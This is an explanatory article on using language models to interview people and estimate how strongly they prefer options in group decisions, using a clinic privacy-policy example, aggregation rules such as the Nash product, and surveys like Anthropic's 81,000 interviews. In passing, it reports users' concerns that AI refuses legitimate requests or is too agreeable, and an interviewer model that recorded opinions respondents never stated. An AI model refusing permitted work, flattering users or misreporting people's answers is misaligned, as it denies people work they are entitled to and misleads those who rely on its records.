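# Using language models to find out, or fill in, how much people care about the options in a collective decision

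## Why a joint decision needs to know how much each person cares

Groups of people often have to settle on one option that binds all of them. A town divides a budget, a family agrees on the care of a parent, or a hospital sets a rule for its software. Social choice theory, a branch of economics and philosophy, studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single choice. Most of the voting systems it covers use ballots on which people rank or tick the options. A ranking shows which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. Some decision methods need this information, and researchers now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to obtain it. *Social Choice with Text* (Grandi, Bredereck and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research agenda along these lines, in which text-processing algorithms are part of a group's decision procedure.

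A utility is a number representing how good an option is for one person. The gap between two of a person's utilities measures preference intensity, which is how strongly the person prefers one option to the other. Utilities are cardinal because the distances between them are meaningful, unlike a ranking, which is ordinal and gives only the order. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests ought to count in the decision, present or not.

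### The clinic's decision

Suppose a clinic must decide when its AI assistant may share a patient's messages with family: never (X), always (Y), or only after asking the patient (M). Three stakeholders have a say: Ana, a patient; Ben, a nurse; and Chen, an absent relative. If they don't agree, the clinic goes without an assistant, which is worth 0 to each of them.

| | Never (X) | Ask first (M) | Always (Y) |
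|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, patient | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ben, nurse | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Chen, absent relative | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| First choices | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Utilitarian sum | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Nash product | 120 | 140 | 0 |

Majority rule picks Y because Ben and Chen both put it first. But Y is only 2 points better than X for each of them, and 10 points worse for Ana. An aggregation rule, a formula that turns everyone's utilities into one group choice, can take those gaps into account. The utilitarian sum picks the option with the highest total utility, which here is X. The Nash product multiplies everyone's gains over the disagreement point (what each person gets if the group reaches no agreement) and picks the option with the largest product, which here is M.

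The product is higher for M than for X because it depends on the proportional change in each person's gain. Moving from X to M cuts Ana's gain by 30% but raises Ben's by a quarter and Chen's by a third, so the product rises by about 17%. Y scores zero because Ana gains nothing from it, however much Ben and Chen might gain. Some people think this protects Ana, while others think it gives her a veto.

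Rankings alone could not have decided between X and M. Ana would rank X first, M second and Y last whether she valued M at 5, 7 or 9. But at 5, both the sum and the product would pick X, and at 9, both would pick M.

### What the numbers mean

The product comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which also explains what a utility of 7 could mean. If Ana values X at 10 and Y at 0, then M is worth 7 to her when she is indifferent between a certain M and a gamble with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Y. Nash asked what two rational bargainers would agree on, and imposed three conditions: there must be no other available bargain that both prefer, removing bargains they would not have chosen must not change the outcome, and bargainers in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Only maximizing the product meets all three. Nash's argument covered two people, and later economists extended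 the product to larger groups. Nash also assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", which real groups lack.

A person's choices between gambles determine their utilities only up to the choice of a unit and a zero. If we halve all of Ana's scores, they still describe the same preferences, but the sums become 12 for X, 12.5 for M and 11 for Y, so the winner changes from X to M. Adding Ana's 10 to Ben's 4 assumes that a point means the same for both, which no data on their separate choices can establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains why this assumption matters. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, including that unanimous preferences prevail and that nobody is a dictator. Cardinal scores do not help if they cannot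 be compared between people, but once gains and losses are comparable, the utilitarian sum satisfies every condition on the list.

The Nash product avoids the problem of units, since halving Ana's scores halves every product and leaves M ahead. But it depends on where each person's zero is set. If going without an assistant were worth 3 to Ana, her gains would be 7 from X and 4 from M, and X would win by 84 to 80. The ranking by sum would stay the same, because subtracting 3 from all of Ana's scores lowers every total equally. The main concerns when using the sum are therefore whether people use the scale alike and whether they exaggerate. Anyone using the product should also find out what each person would have without a deal.

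Another rule, the egalitarian rule, picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. In the clinic, this is again M. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats this rule, the sum and the product as alternative objectives for training one model on behalf of several parties.

### The case for asking about strength

People who train language models face the same gap in their data as the clinic does in its ballots. In the usual procedure, a person sees two answers from a model and marks the better one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether these comparisons contain enough information to achieve high average utility across users who differ. Its measure, distortion, is the average utility attainable with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, divided by the average utility the method achieves. In the clinic example, majority rule has a distortion of 17/11, or about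 1.5.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred model. Their proof considers two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two possible sets of preferences agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Both produce identical comparison data, so any method must return the same model for both, even though they favor different models. In the paper's example, one model wins on style in two prompts out of three, while the other avoids a dangerous medical error on the third.

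Earlier researchers had mostly avoided numerical feedback because they expected noise, poor calibration and tired annotators. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. Annotators reported that each judgment took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. In a test small enough for annotators to say which of two whole models they preferred, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. On a larger run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often, but training on the amounts did better when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its stated importance (57% compared with 53%). This is good evidence that strength of preference is worth recording, but it doesn't show how to weigh Ana's preferences against Ben's, because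 Whitfill and Slocum treat all the labels as evidence about one preference, the developer's, and the amounts were hypothetical.

### Which compromise people prefer

When the sum and the product favour different options, one consideration in choosing between them is which results people find acceptable. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) studied this with adults in the United States, who read about three equally large groups and three health proposals and chose the "best compromise". In one case, the first proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $51, $1 and $1 for the three groups, the second by $1, $101 and $101, and the third by $51 for every group. The second proposal has the largest sum of savings, and the third has the largest product.

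Where the rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the product's option in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's option in 37. With charts, the count for the product's option rose to between 145 and 165 of 216, even when the chart showed totals as areas, which might have nudged people towards the sum. A simple preference for equality does not seem to explain this. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality, and people chose the product's option wherever the two disagreed, whatever the size of the penalty.

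*What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021) found a weaker preference in the same direction. Students in Israel and Poland chose which projects a shopping mall should fund, given the revenue each would bring to five stores. They picked the product rule's bundle most often (37% and 41%), followed by the sum rule's (31% and 29%), but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. They then ranked verbal descriptions of the rules' aims and put maximizing total revenue clearly first. Rosenfeld and Talmon reasonably suspect that their wording affected this ranking, since "equalizing the revenue boost" only loosely describes a product. Still, a clinic that asks its stakeholders to vote on a principle may get a different rule from the one their judgments of particular cases would support.

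Language models are an unreliable guide to which rule to choose. In the study by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. When the sum and the product recommended the same option, most people chose it, but GPT-4 often did no better than chance on the main set of scenarios. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly among people with different tastes. In one problem, 33% of human respondents proposed the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other three models never did. When given a menu of divisions, though, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly selected the equal one, so their answers depended on the form of the question as much as on any settled view of fairness.

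The problem persists in later models. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had 20 models assign tasks to a simulated community and scored them on efficiency multiplied by equality. Most favoured efficiency, and 15 of the 20 scored below random assignment. Threats and temptations in the prompt also changed their allocations. In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models judged whether their own share of a treasure was acceptable, and their answers matched those of individual people 55 to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, reached 61%, less than a small open model. These tasks differ from choosing a compromise, but the results are still evidence against giving a model the clinic's problem and asking for a fair answer. It is safer to choose the rule openly, compute its result, and use the model to fill in the table.

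### Why conversation, and three jobs for a model

Filling in the table is the hard part. The clinic's table has only nine cells. But if the clinic chose one of its three policies separately for test results, appointments, bills and mental health notes, there would be 81 combinations and 243 cells, too many for people to fill in through a questionnaire.

Numbers are also hard to work with. Rosenfeld and Talmon first asked participants to put together their own bundles, but switched to ready-made ones because most participants found the task too long and technical. In the study by Moore and colleagues, when both rules recommended the same option, people who saw only numbers found it in 56 of 132 answers, compared with 85 or more for people who saw charts. Participants in both studies were reading other people's utilities, and stating one's own may be easier. Whitfill and Slocum's annotators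 managed it with a familiar unit and one pair of answers at a time. But Ana has no obvious number to put on a message about her test results. She can explain in a few sentences that her sister can be told about appointments and her father should be told nothing, and those sentences apply to many of the 81 combinations. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that when a system has little record of a person's past choices, it makes much better predictions from a free-text description of the person's tastes than from the choices of similar users.

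Chen is not available. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the ideal that everyone affected by a decision would negotiate it in person, and accept that this is seldom feasible. They propose that an AI system choose among less demanding substitutes, including a simulated negotiation with reasonable guesses for the interests it does not know. The system should weigh the expected Nash product against the effort each method takes, so it should find out more about a person when the answer could improve the decision enough to justify the effort. In the clinic, finding out more about Chen could improve the decision that much. If Chen valued M at 3 instead of 4, X would have the higher Nash product, 120 to 105, so a guess that was wrong by one point would change the policy for everyone.

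A language model can do three jobs here. It can interview Ana to elicit her utilities, which means getting them by asking her, and she can correct a misunderstanding on the spot. It can also impute a score for an option Ana never discussed, such as sharing only in an emergency, by inferring it from what she said about the others. Ana has not confirmed that score, but someone could still ask her. Finally, it can simulate a person who was never interviewed, such as Chen, in which case the number for Chen in the table is not based on anything Chen has said about the decision.

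## Conducting the interview

Before a model interviews Ana to elicit her utilities, someone has to decide what it may ask her. It could read out a fixed questionnaire, which would make her answers easy to compare with Ben's but give her no chance to talk about her father. It could instead make up every question as it goes, but then Ana and Ben might discuss different things.

A common compromise is to write the main questions in advance and let the model add its own follow-ups. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared such a system with human interviewers who had some training but were not experts. They randomly assigned 41 students to a typed interview with either the model or a person about times when the students had needed help with their studies. The model asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text per interview. Two raters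 scored the answers for specificity on a five-point scale and found no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point. Only students interviewed by the model skipped questions. The model was small enough to run on the researchers' own server, which would suit a clinic that does not want to send patients' answers to an outside company.

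These systems also tend to go wrong when asking follow-up questions. On the first day of that study, the model repeated questions and once produced long passages unrelated to the interview, so the researchers threw out four interviews and revised the system. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Conversational Interviewing* that when they tried replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5, the interviewer asked so many follow-ups that interviews ran far too long, and they went back to the older model. Anyone who changes the model behind an interview should therefore test the script again.

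One way to do this is to try the interviewer on simulated respondents. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 studies with five AI interviewers and 450 people. They scored the interviews on measures such as how many of the planned topics they covered, how well the questions followed from earlier answers, and how many questions suggested a desired answer. Across 12 measures, scores from simulated interviews had an average correlation of 0.86 with scores from real ones. But the simulation leaves out hostile respondents and people with mental or physical impairments, some of whom a clinic would have to interview. The measures also assess only the quality of the conversation, so an interviewer could score well and still get Ana's utilities wrong.

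### Open questions or concrete cases

Much of the current work builds on *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). In that study, GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, yes-or-no questions, or questions about specific cases that it invented. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used the conversation or the paragraph to predict each person's answers to new cases.

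Across 388 participants, yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three domains, though the difference for stealing bread was not statistically reliable. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where tastes vary widely. People generally found the interviews less demanding than writing, especially when they only answered yes or no or judged a case. Their later judgments showed no sign that the interviews had changed their preferences.

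Specific cases can also bring out exceptions that people forget when they speak in general terms. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Ana might say that her family should never see her messages, but then want her sister to know if she were unconscious in an emergency. It makes sense to begin with open questions to learn what matters to her, then use specific cases to find out where her general statements stop applying.

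None of this measured preference intensity. Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 on the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. If a model gives a 90% probability that Ana would accept M, her answer is easy to predict, but she may care about it a great deal or hardly at all.

### Typing, talking and dropping out

AI interviewers are already used on a large scale, for instance in an interview study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Wuttke and colleagues randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer by voice, by typed chat, or by whichever of the two they preferred. Participants then filled in a standard survey on the same topic and compared the two experiences.

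A large majority of participants who finished said the conversation captured their individual views better than the standard survey did, and they also found it more engaging. Yet many said they would rather have the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Effort is a likely reason, since typed answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange. Participants who chose to speak had a strong preference for the conversation. The survey always came second, after participants had spent about ten minutes thinking about the topic, so the results might have been different in the other order.

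People who spoke used about twice as many words as those who typed (609 compared with 300 on average), but only 56% of people in voice interviews had no difficulty giving their answers, compared with 79% of those who typed. Most people who had a choice typed, and drop-out was highest among those who had to speak. The final analysis covered 571 of the 1,039 participants, partly because of drop-out and partly because the researchers could not match the records of about a quarter of participants, who had to enter an ID number by hand.

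Telephone interviews lose people even earlier. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) had an AI interviewer call 104 members of a US survey panel. Of the 70 who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, which disclosed that the caller was an AI, and 30 finished. The panel members had all previously opted for telephone surveys, so a clinic calling its patients without warning might do worse. People who hang up on an AI caller may well also dislike the idea of the AI assistant the clinic is deciding about, so if the clinic counts only completed calls, it will probably underestimate how many people would be happy without one.

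Even people who finish an AI interview don't always prefer the format. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, a 2026 experience report, covers 66 people who completed one. Of these, 38% leaned toward a human interviewer, 20% leaned toward an AI, and the rest were in the middle. The analysis excluded people who gave up partway.

Voice interviews have particular drawbacks for measuring intensity. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), some of whom develop AI voice interviewers commercially, reviewed the evidence on them in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*. They put the error rate of live transcription at about 11% of words, roughly twice the rate for the best systems overall, and note that people tend to round numbers more when they speak. Systems that turn speech into text before interpreting it also lose the tone of voice, which might have shown how strongly someone feels. An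 interviewing model can also record a strength of opinion that the respondent didn't state. An early version of Leybzon and colleagues' telephone system chose "somewhat liberal" when people answered "liberal" to a question that offered "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". They changed it to ask which people meant.

### Choosing the next question

So far, either a researcher or the model's own judgment has determined the next question. A more systematic method keeps a probability distribution over the person's possible utilities and uses it to select the question. Suppose the system starts with three equally likely possibilities: Ben prefers X to Y by 2 points, Y to X by 2 points, or Y to X by 6 points. It asks him whether he would choose X or Y.

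People don't always choose the option they value more, so the system needs to know how likely each answer is under each possibility. Many systems use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing Y rises with the gap between the utilities:

P(Ben chooses Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(Y) − u(X)) / T))

Here u(Y) and u(X) are Ben's utilities, and T sets how noisy his choices are. If T is 2, he chooses Y with a probability of 27%, 73% or 95% under the three possibilities.

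Ben chooses Y. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability of this answer if that possibility is true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For the possibility that Ben prefers Y by 2 points, multiplying gives 1/3 × 0.73 = 0.24, and dividing by the total of 0.65 gives 37%.

| Possible preference | At the start | Chance of choosing Y | After Ben chooses Y | After he also refuses the trade-off |
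|---|---|---|---|---|
| X by 2 points | 33% | 27% | 14% | 24% |
| Y by 2 points | 33% | 73% | 37% | 51% |
| Y by 6 points | 33% | 95% | 49% | 24% |

Ben's true gap is 2 points, but the system now assigns a higher probability to 6 points. The expected gap has risen from 2 to 3.4 because someone with a strong preference would choose Y more reliably. The system can correct this by offering a trade-off. Suppose Ben's earlier answers showed that an extra hour of paperwork makes an option 4 points worse for him, and the system asks whether he would still choose Y if it came with that hour. If he says no, the probability of a 2-point gap rises to 51%, and the expected gap returns to 2.

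The system chooses between possible questions by their expected information gain. This is the current uncertainty about the person's utilities minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(U) − Σ P(a | q) H(U | a, q)

In this formula, U stands for the person's utilities, q for the question and a for each possible answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits that is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. On average, Ben's first answer would reduce the entropy from 1.58 bits to 1.30 bits, so the question's expected gain is 0.28 bits.

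A question can have almost no expected gain even when its answer is hard to predict. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a mystery person. Asking whether the person is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits, because the answer would be just as uncertain if the player already knew who the person was. In the clinic, asking Ben whether the assistant's messages should be blue or green would waste a turn in the same way.

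### From news articles to investments

Bayesian methods for choosing questions are older than language models, but they needed someone to specify in advance which features of the options might matter. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that instead has GPT-4 list ten features that might affect a person's choice, such as whether an article is about science. A Bayesian model then works out which comparison would be most informative, GPT-4 puts it into words, and the model uses the person's answer to update the weight on each feature.

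In tests with about 40 people per method, OPEN predicted people's preferences among news articles better than GPT-4 did when GPT-4 both chose the questions and made the predictions. OPEN's feature weights also predicted people's choices better than their own rankings of the features by importance did. This suggests that people may reveal how much something matters to them through trade-offs even when they can't describe it well.

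Choudhury and colleagues dropped the fixed list of features. Their language model writes possible descriptions of the person and discards those that conflict with earlier answers. The second step is necessary because even GPT-4o often proposed such descriptions. In 20 Questions, GPT-4o identified the right animal 93% of the time with this method, compared with 45% when it simply made up its own questions. The method also improved film recommendations for 200 simulated users after five multiple-choice questions. A version that chose questions by how unpredictable their answers were, instead of by information gain, did no better on this task than simple prompting.

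*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest full system. The system can ask people to compare two options, say which of two considerations matters more, or confirm a strict rule, and it chooses questions by expected information gain. It also converts free text into evidence about the same set of weights, so a remark like Ana's about her father could count alongside her choices. Its starting probabilities come from survey data on similar people. In simulated interviews with five types of investor, its first recommendation fell short of the best portfolio by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.68 for OPEN. After five questions its shortfall was 0.04, more than 90% below OPEN's.

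These are large gains, but the investors were language models whose hidden utilities followed a linear formula, as the system assumes. Real people's preferences are less orderly, and Ana's wish to tell her sister but not her father, except perhaps in an emergency, would be a harder test.

Other researchers have tried to build skill at choosing questions into the language model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* makes the method of choosing questions replaceable, so researchers can compare it with random questions and see how much adaptive choice adds. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a Bayesian system, and training on questions with high expected information gain worked consistently better than training on random ones. The number of attempts the model needed to guess a word fell from 32 to 3.4, and its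 film recommendations improved greatly. But the skill did not carry over to a new type of task, so a clinic could not assume that a model trained on films would ask good questions about privacy.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is a time limit, like the five minutes in the study by Li and colleagues. Fatigue is one reason to set a limit, and the shorter answers after ten typed exchanges give a rough idea of where to set it. Length matters by phone too. In the survey by Leybzon and colleagues, 57% of the people who started the 123-question version finished, compared with 73% for that version and a 46-question version combined.

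A system that tracks its own uncertainty can stop asking questions once further answers make little difference. Tiwari and colleagues' system stops when its estimate of how the person would rank the options has been stable for several turns. Asking more questions did not always improve its recommendations, which for two of the five investor types were best early on and then fluctuated.

This rule suits a system that recommends something to one person, but it could end the clinic's interviews too soon. Even when Ana's ranking is settled, the group's choice may depend on how much she values M. The clinic should stop when no plausible answer would change the group's choice. Suppose it already has Ana's and Chen's utilities. Y can then win under the utilitarian sum only if Ben prefers it to X by more than 8 points, and it cannot win under the Nash product. None of the three possibilities for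 Ben comes close to that, so the clinic didn't need to ask him about X and Y. It should have asked about X and M, since M would win under the sum if Ben preferred it to X by more than 2 points, and under the product if he valued it at least 8% more.

### Helping people work out what they think

All these methods assume that people already have utilities, but Ana may never have thought about an AI assistant before the interview. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, University of Waterloo, 2025) describes a dialogue designed for this situation. The dialogue produces a separate reward model for each person, meaning a model that judges new cases as that person would.

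The dialogue has two stages. In the first, the person comments on a varied set of examples, and a language model suggests which features seem to guide their judgments and which others they might consider. The person responds, and can go through the examples again if their view has changed. In the second stage, the language model estimates the probability that the person would approve of each remaining example, and asks about the one whose estimate is closest to 50%. It repeats this until its uncertainty about every example is below a set threshold. The finished reward model is a language model that receives the whole conversation before it judges a new case.

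Blair and colleagues tested a shortened version of the reflective dialogue, with at most one repetition of each stage. In one study, 21 people judged whether a simulated agent picking apples behaved respectfully toward others. The personal reward models matched their judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% without the dialogue. In a second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. But small neural networks trained on 30 labeled examples per person reached 79% on the car dilemmas, where people agreed with one another more than in the apple study. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when people differ a lot and there is little time to question them.

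Several participants changed their definition of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They may have thought the matter through, or the system may have influenced them. The reward models also give only a yes or no, which is not enough for the utilitarian sum or the Nash product. *Deliberative Machines*, a thesis from the same university, presents both the dialogue and a method that uses the Nash product to write consensus statements. But that method works from people's stated opinions and represents their preferences in its own way.

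### Asking Ana how much she cares

In Ana's interview, the model could start by asking what would worry her if the assistant shared her messages. She says that her father must not find out anything about her health, but that it helps when her sister knows about her appointments. When the model asks her to rank the three policies, she puts "never" first, "ask first" second and "always" last. Like a ballot, this ranking shows which policies she prefers to others.

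To find out how strongly Ana holds these preferences, the model asks her to imagine that the clinic could adopt "ask first" or draw lots between "never" and "always", with equal chances. She would take "ask first", so she values it at more than 5 on a scale where "never" is 10 and "always" is 0. The model then raises the chance of "never" to 90%. Ana now prefers to draw lots, so she values "ask first" at less than 9. At 70% she can't decide, and the model records a 7.

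The model also has to find Ana's disagreement point, so it asks whether having no assistant would be better or worse for her than having one that always shares her messages. She says they would be equally bad, which puts the disagreement point at 0.

Finally, the model checks its understanding by asking, "You could live with being asked first, but never sharing would be clearly better. Is that right?" Ana says yes, as long as the request reaches her in private, because she could not refuse with her father in the room. The clinic's table has no separate column for that, so the model asks her to value two versions of "ask first", one where the request is private and one where it isn't.

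## Chatbot interviews about how AI should behave

The clinic has to choose one policy for its assistant. Companies that build language models make similar choices for all their users, such as how readily a model should refuse a request or contradict a user. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes the two main documents that set out these choices, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies use these texts in training, so changing the wording can change how a model behaves.

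Since 2023, both companies have also asked members of the public what they want from AI. To weigh how much people care, a company would need a record of how strongly each person prefers one kind of behavior to another, and a rule for combining those records.

### Anthropic Interviewer

The largest of these consultations used a version of Claude prompted to conduct interviews, described in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025). Researchers give the model a research goal, their hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. The model drafts the questions, and the researchers edit them. The model then interviews each person in a typed chat for 10 to 15 minutes, adding its own follow-up questions. Researchers analyze the transcripts with the model's help, and a separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts how many people raised each one.

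Anthropic first tested the tool by interviewing 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms about how they used AI at work. Of these, 1,000 came from a broad range of occupations, 125 worked in creative fields and 125 were scientists. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave similar ratings for how well it captured their thoughts. The test had no comparison group, though, and Wuttke and colleagues found that people who praise an AI interview may still prefer a survey.

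The test also gave a reason to be cautious about what people report in interviews. About 65% of participants said AI mainly helped them do their tasks, and 35% said it mainly did the tasks for them. In Anthropic's analysis of actual Claude conversations, the split was almost even, at 47% and 49%. The two samples contained different people, and some users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which could explain some of the difference. But people may also describe their habits as they would like them to be. A clinic that asked Ben how often he would check the assistant's messages could have the same problem.

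Anthropic tried to measure a kind of intensity in this test by classifying how strongly each transcript expressed emotions such as satisfaction, worry and trust. Game developers and visual artists combined high satisfaction with high worry, which a single score would have hidden. The ratings came from text alone, without tone of voice or facial expressions. They also describe feelings about AI at work in general, so an illustrator's worry is not a measure of how much better one rule for AI would be for her than another.

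### The 81,000 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results. The chatbot asked everyone the same main questions: what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued.

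Follow-up questions often changed people's answers. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, they named something outside work. For example, a wish to automate emails came from wanting more time with family.

Claude then assigned each person's main hope to one of nine categories. The largest were doing better work (19%), personal transformation (14%) and help with managing daily life (14%). A person's concerns could fall into several categories, and people raised 2.3 on average. The most common were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Claude also rated the attitude to AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, and 67% of people scored 5 or above.

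Some of the concerns are about how a model should behave. About 12% of people thought AI was too restricted, for instance because it refused legitimate requests, and 11% thought it was too agreeable. If Anthropic were deciding whether Claude should refuse less often, it would need to know how much each person would gain or lose from the change, but the percentages only show how many people raised each concern. The rating from 1 to 7 does measure degree, but it covers AI as a whole, so two people with the same rating could want opposite rules about refusals.

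Counting mentions can also rank concerns in the wrong order. Unreliability came up most often, but concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. The counts also depend on the classification method. The figure for unreliability was 27% when Claude classified the answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it searched the whole interview for it.

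Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, which may have made the answers more positive and encouraged people to name the downside of whatever they had just wished for. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. Anthropic replies that question order should have produced equally strong links between hopes and matching fears on every topic, but the strength of those links varied a good deal. Order is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still affect some topics more than others.

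### Objections from qualitative researchers

Anthropic called this the largest qualitative study ever conducted. Thorpe's *We need to build a qualitative renaissance* describes the controversy that followed among market researchers. Greenbook's *The Prompt* argues that AI tools of this kind run "conversational surveys", which cannot replace in-depth interviews.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), three researchers at Penn State, give the fullest criticism in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*. They argue that a model working from fixed instructions cannot respond to a person's tone and manner as a human interviewer would, and that it has no life history to share. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt to an interviewer with a similar background. A human researcher can also reflect on how their own position affected the conversation and tell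 readers about it, which a model cannot do.

The Substack newsletter benn compares Anthropic's study with a World Bank project in which almost 400 people spent two years interviewing 60,000 people. Researchers in Uzbekistan said the work had given them a new view of their own country. Anthropic needed 25 people and three months, but its staff did not meet the people they were studying.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the interviews. The clinic does not need its interviewer to have a new view of the country, and some patients may tell a machine things they would keep from a nurse. Many people in Anthropic's study valued AI because it did not judge them, although they had chosen to use it. A more serious objection for anyone collecting utilities is that Anthropic did not disclose the prompts behind the follow-up questions, as Cotter and colleagues point out. If an interviewer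 keeps asking what a wish would make possible, most wishes will probably lead to time, money or family. Without the prompts, outsiders cannot tell how much the interviewer's persistence shaped the ranking of hopes.

### Votes that became training rules

An earlier project used no interviewer and went further towards changing a model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that runs public consultations on AI, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

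Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They proposed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that no constitution could fulfill. Participants cast 38,252 votes, which works out to about 38 per person, although the paper reports an average of 34.

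Polis then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Here s is a statement, and each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with it. Suppose group A has 800 people and group B has 200. A statement supported by 90% of A and 85% of B scores 0.77. One supported by 99% of A and 60% of B scores only 0.59, even though more people agree with it overall (91% compared with 89%). The effective threshold was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

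Like the Nash product, this aggregation rule lets one dissatisfied group defeat a proposal. But it multiplies vote shares, not utility gains, so Ana's vote would count no more than Ben's, no matter how much more she had at stake.

Huang and colleagues turned the winning statements into instructions that formed a public constitution. They trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well on language and math. When asked whether the moon landing was a fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to answer. The researchers had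 no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the comparison shows that public votes can change a model's behavior, but not that the model behaved as the voters wanted.

### Rankings and a scale of worry

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge examples instead of writing principles. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for a good answer and could add their own.

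OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To resolve them, a model proposed new wording for the Model Spec and kept the versions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes, and noticed that people wanted the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

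A ranking of four answers, like a ballot, shows only their order. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each behavior on its own, without weighing, for example, more freedom to generate erotica against the safety of children. The extra hour of paperwork that Ben was asked about was a trade-off of this kind.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, considering safety policy and product plans as well as the rankings. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

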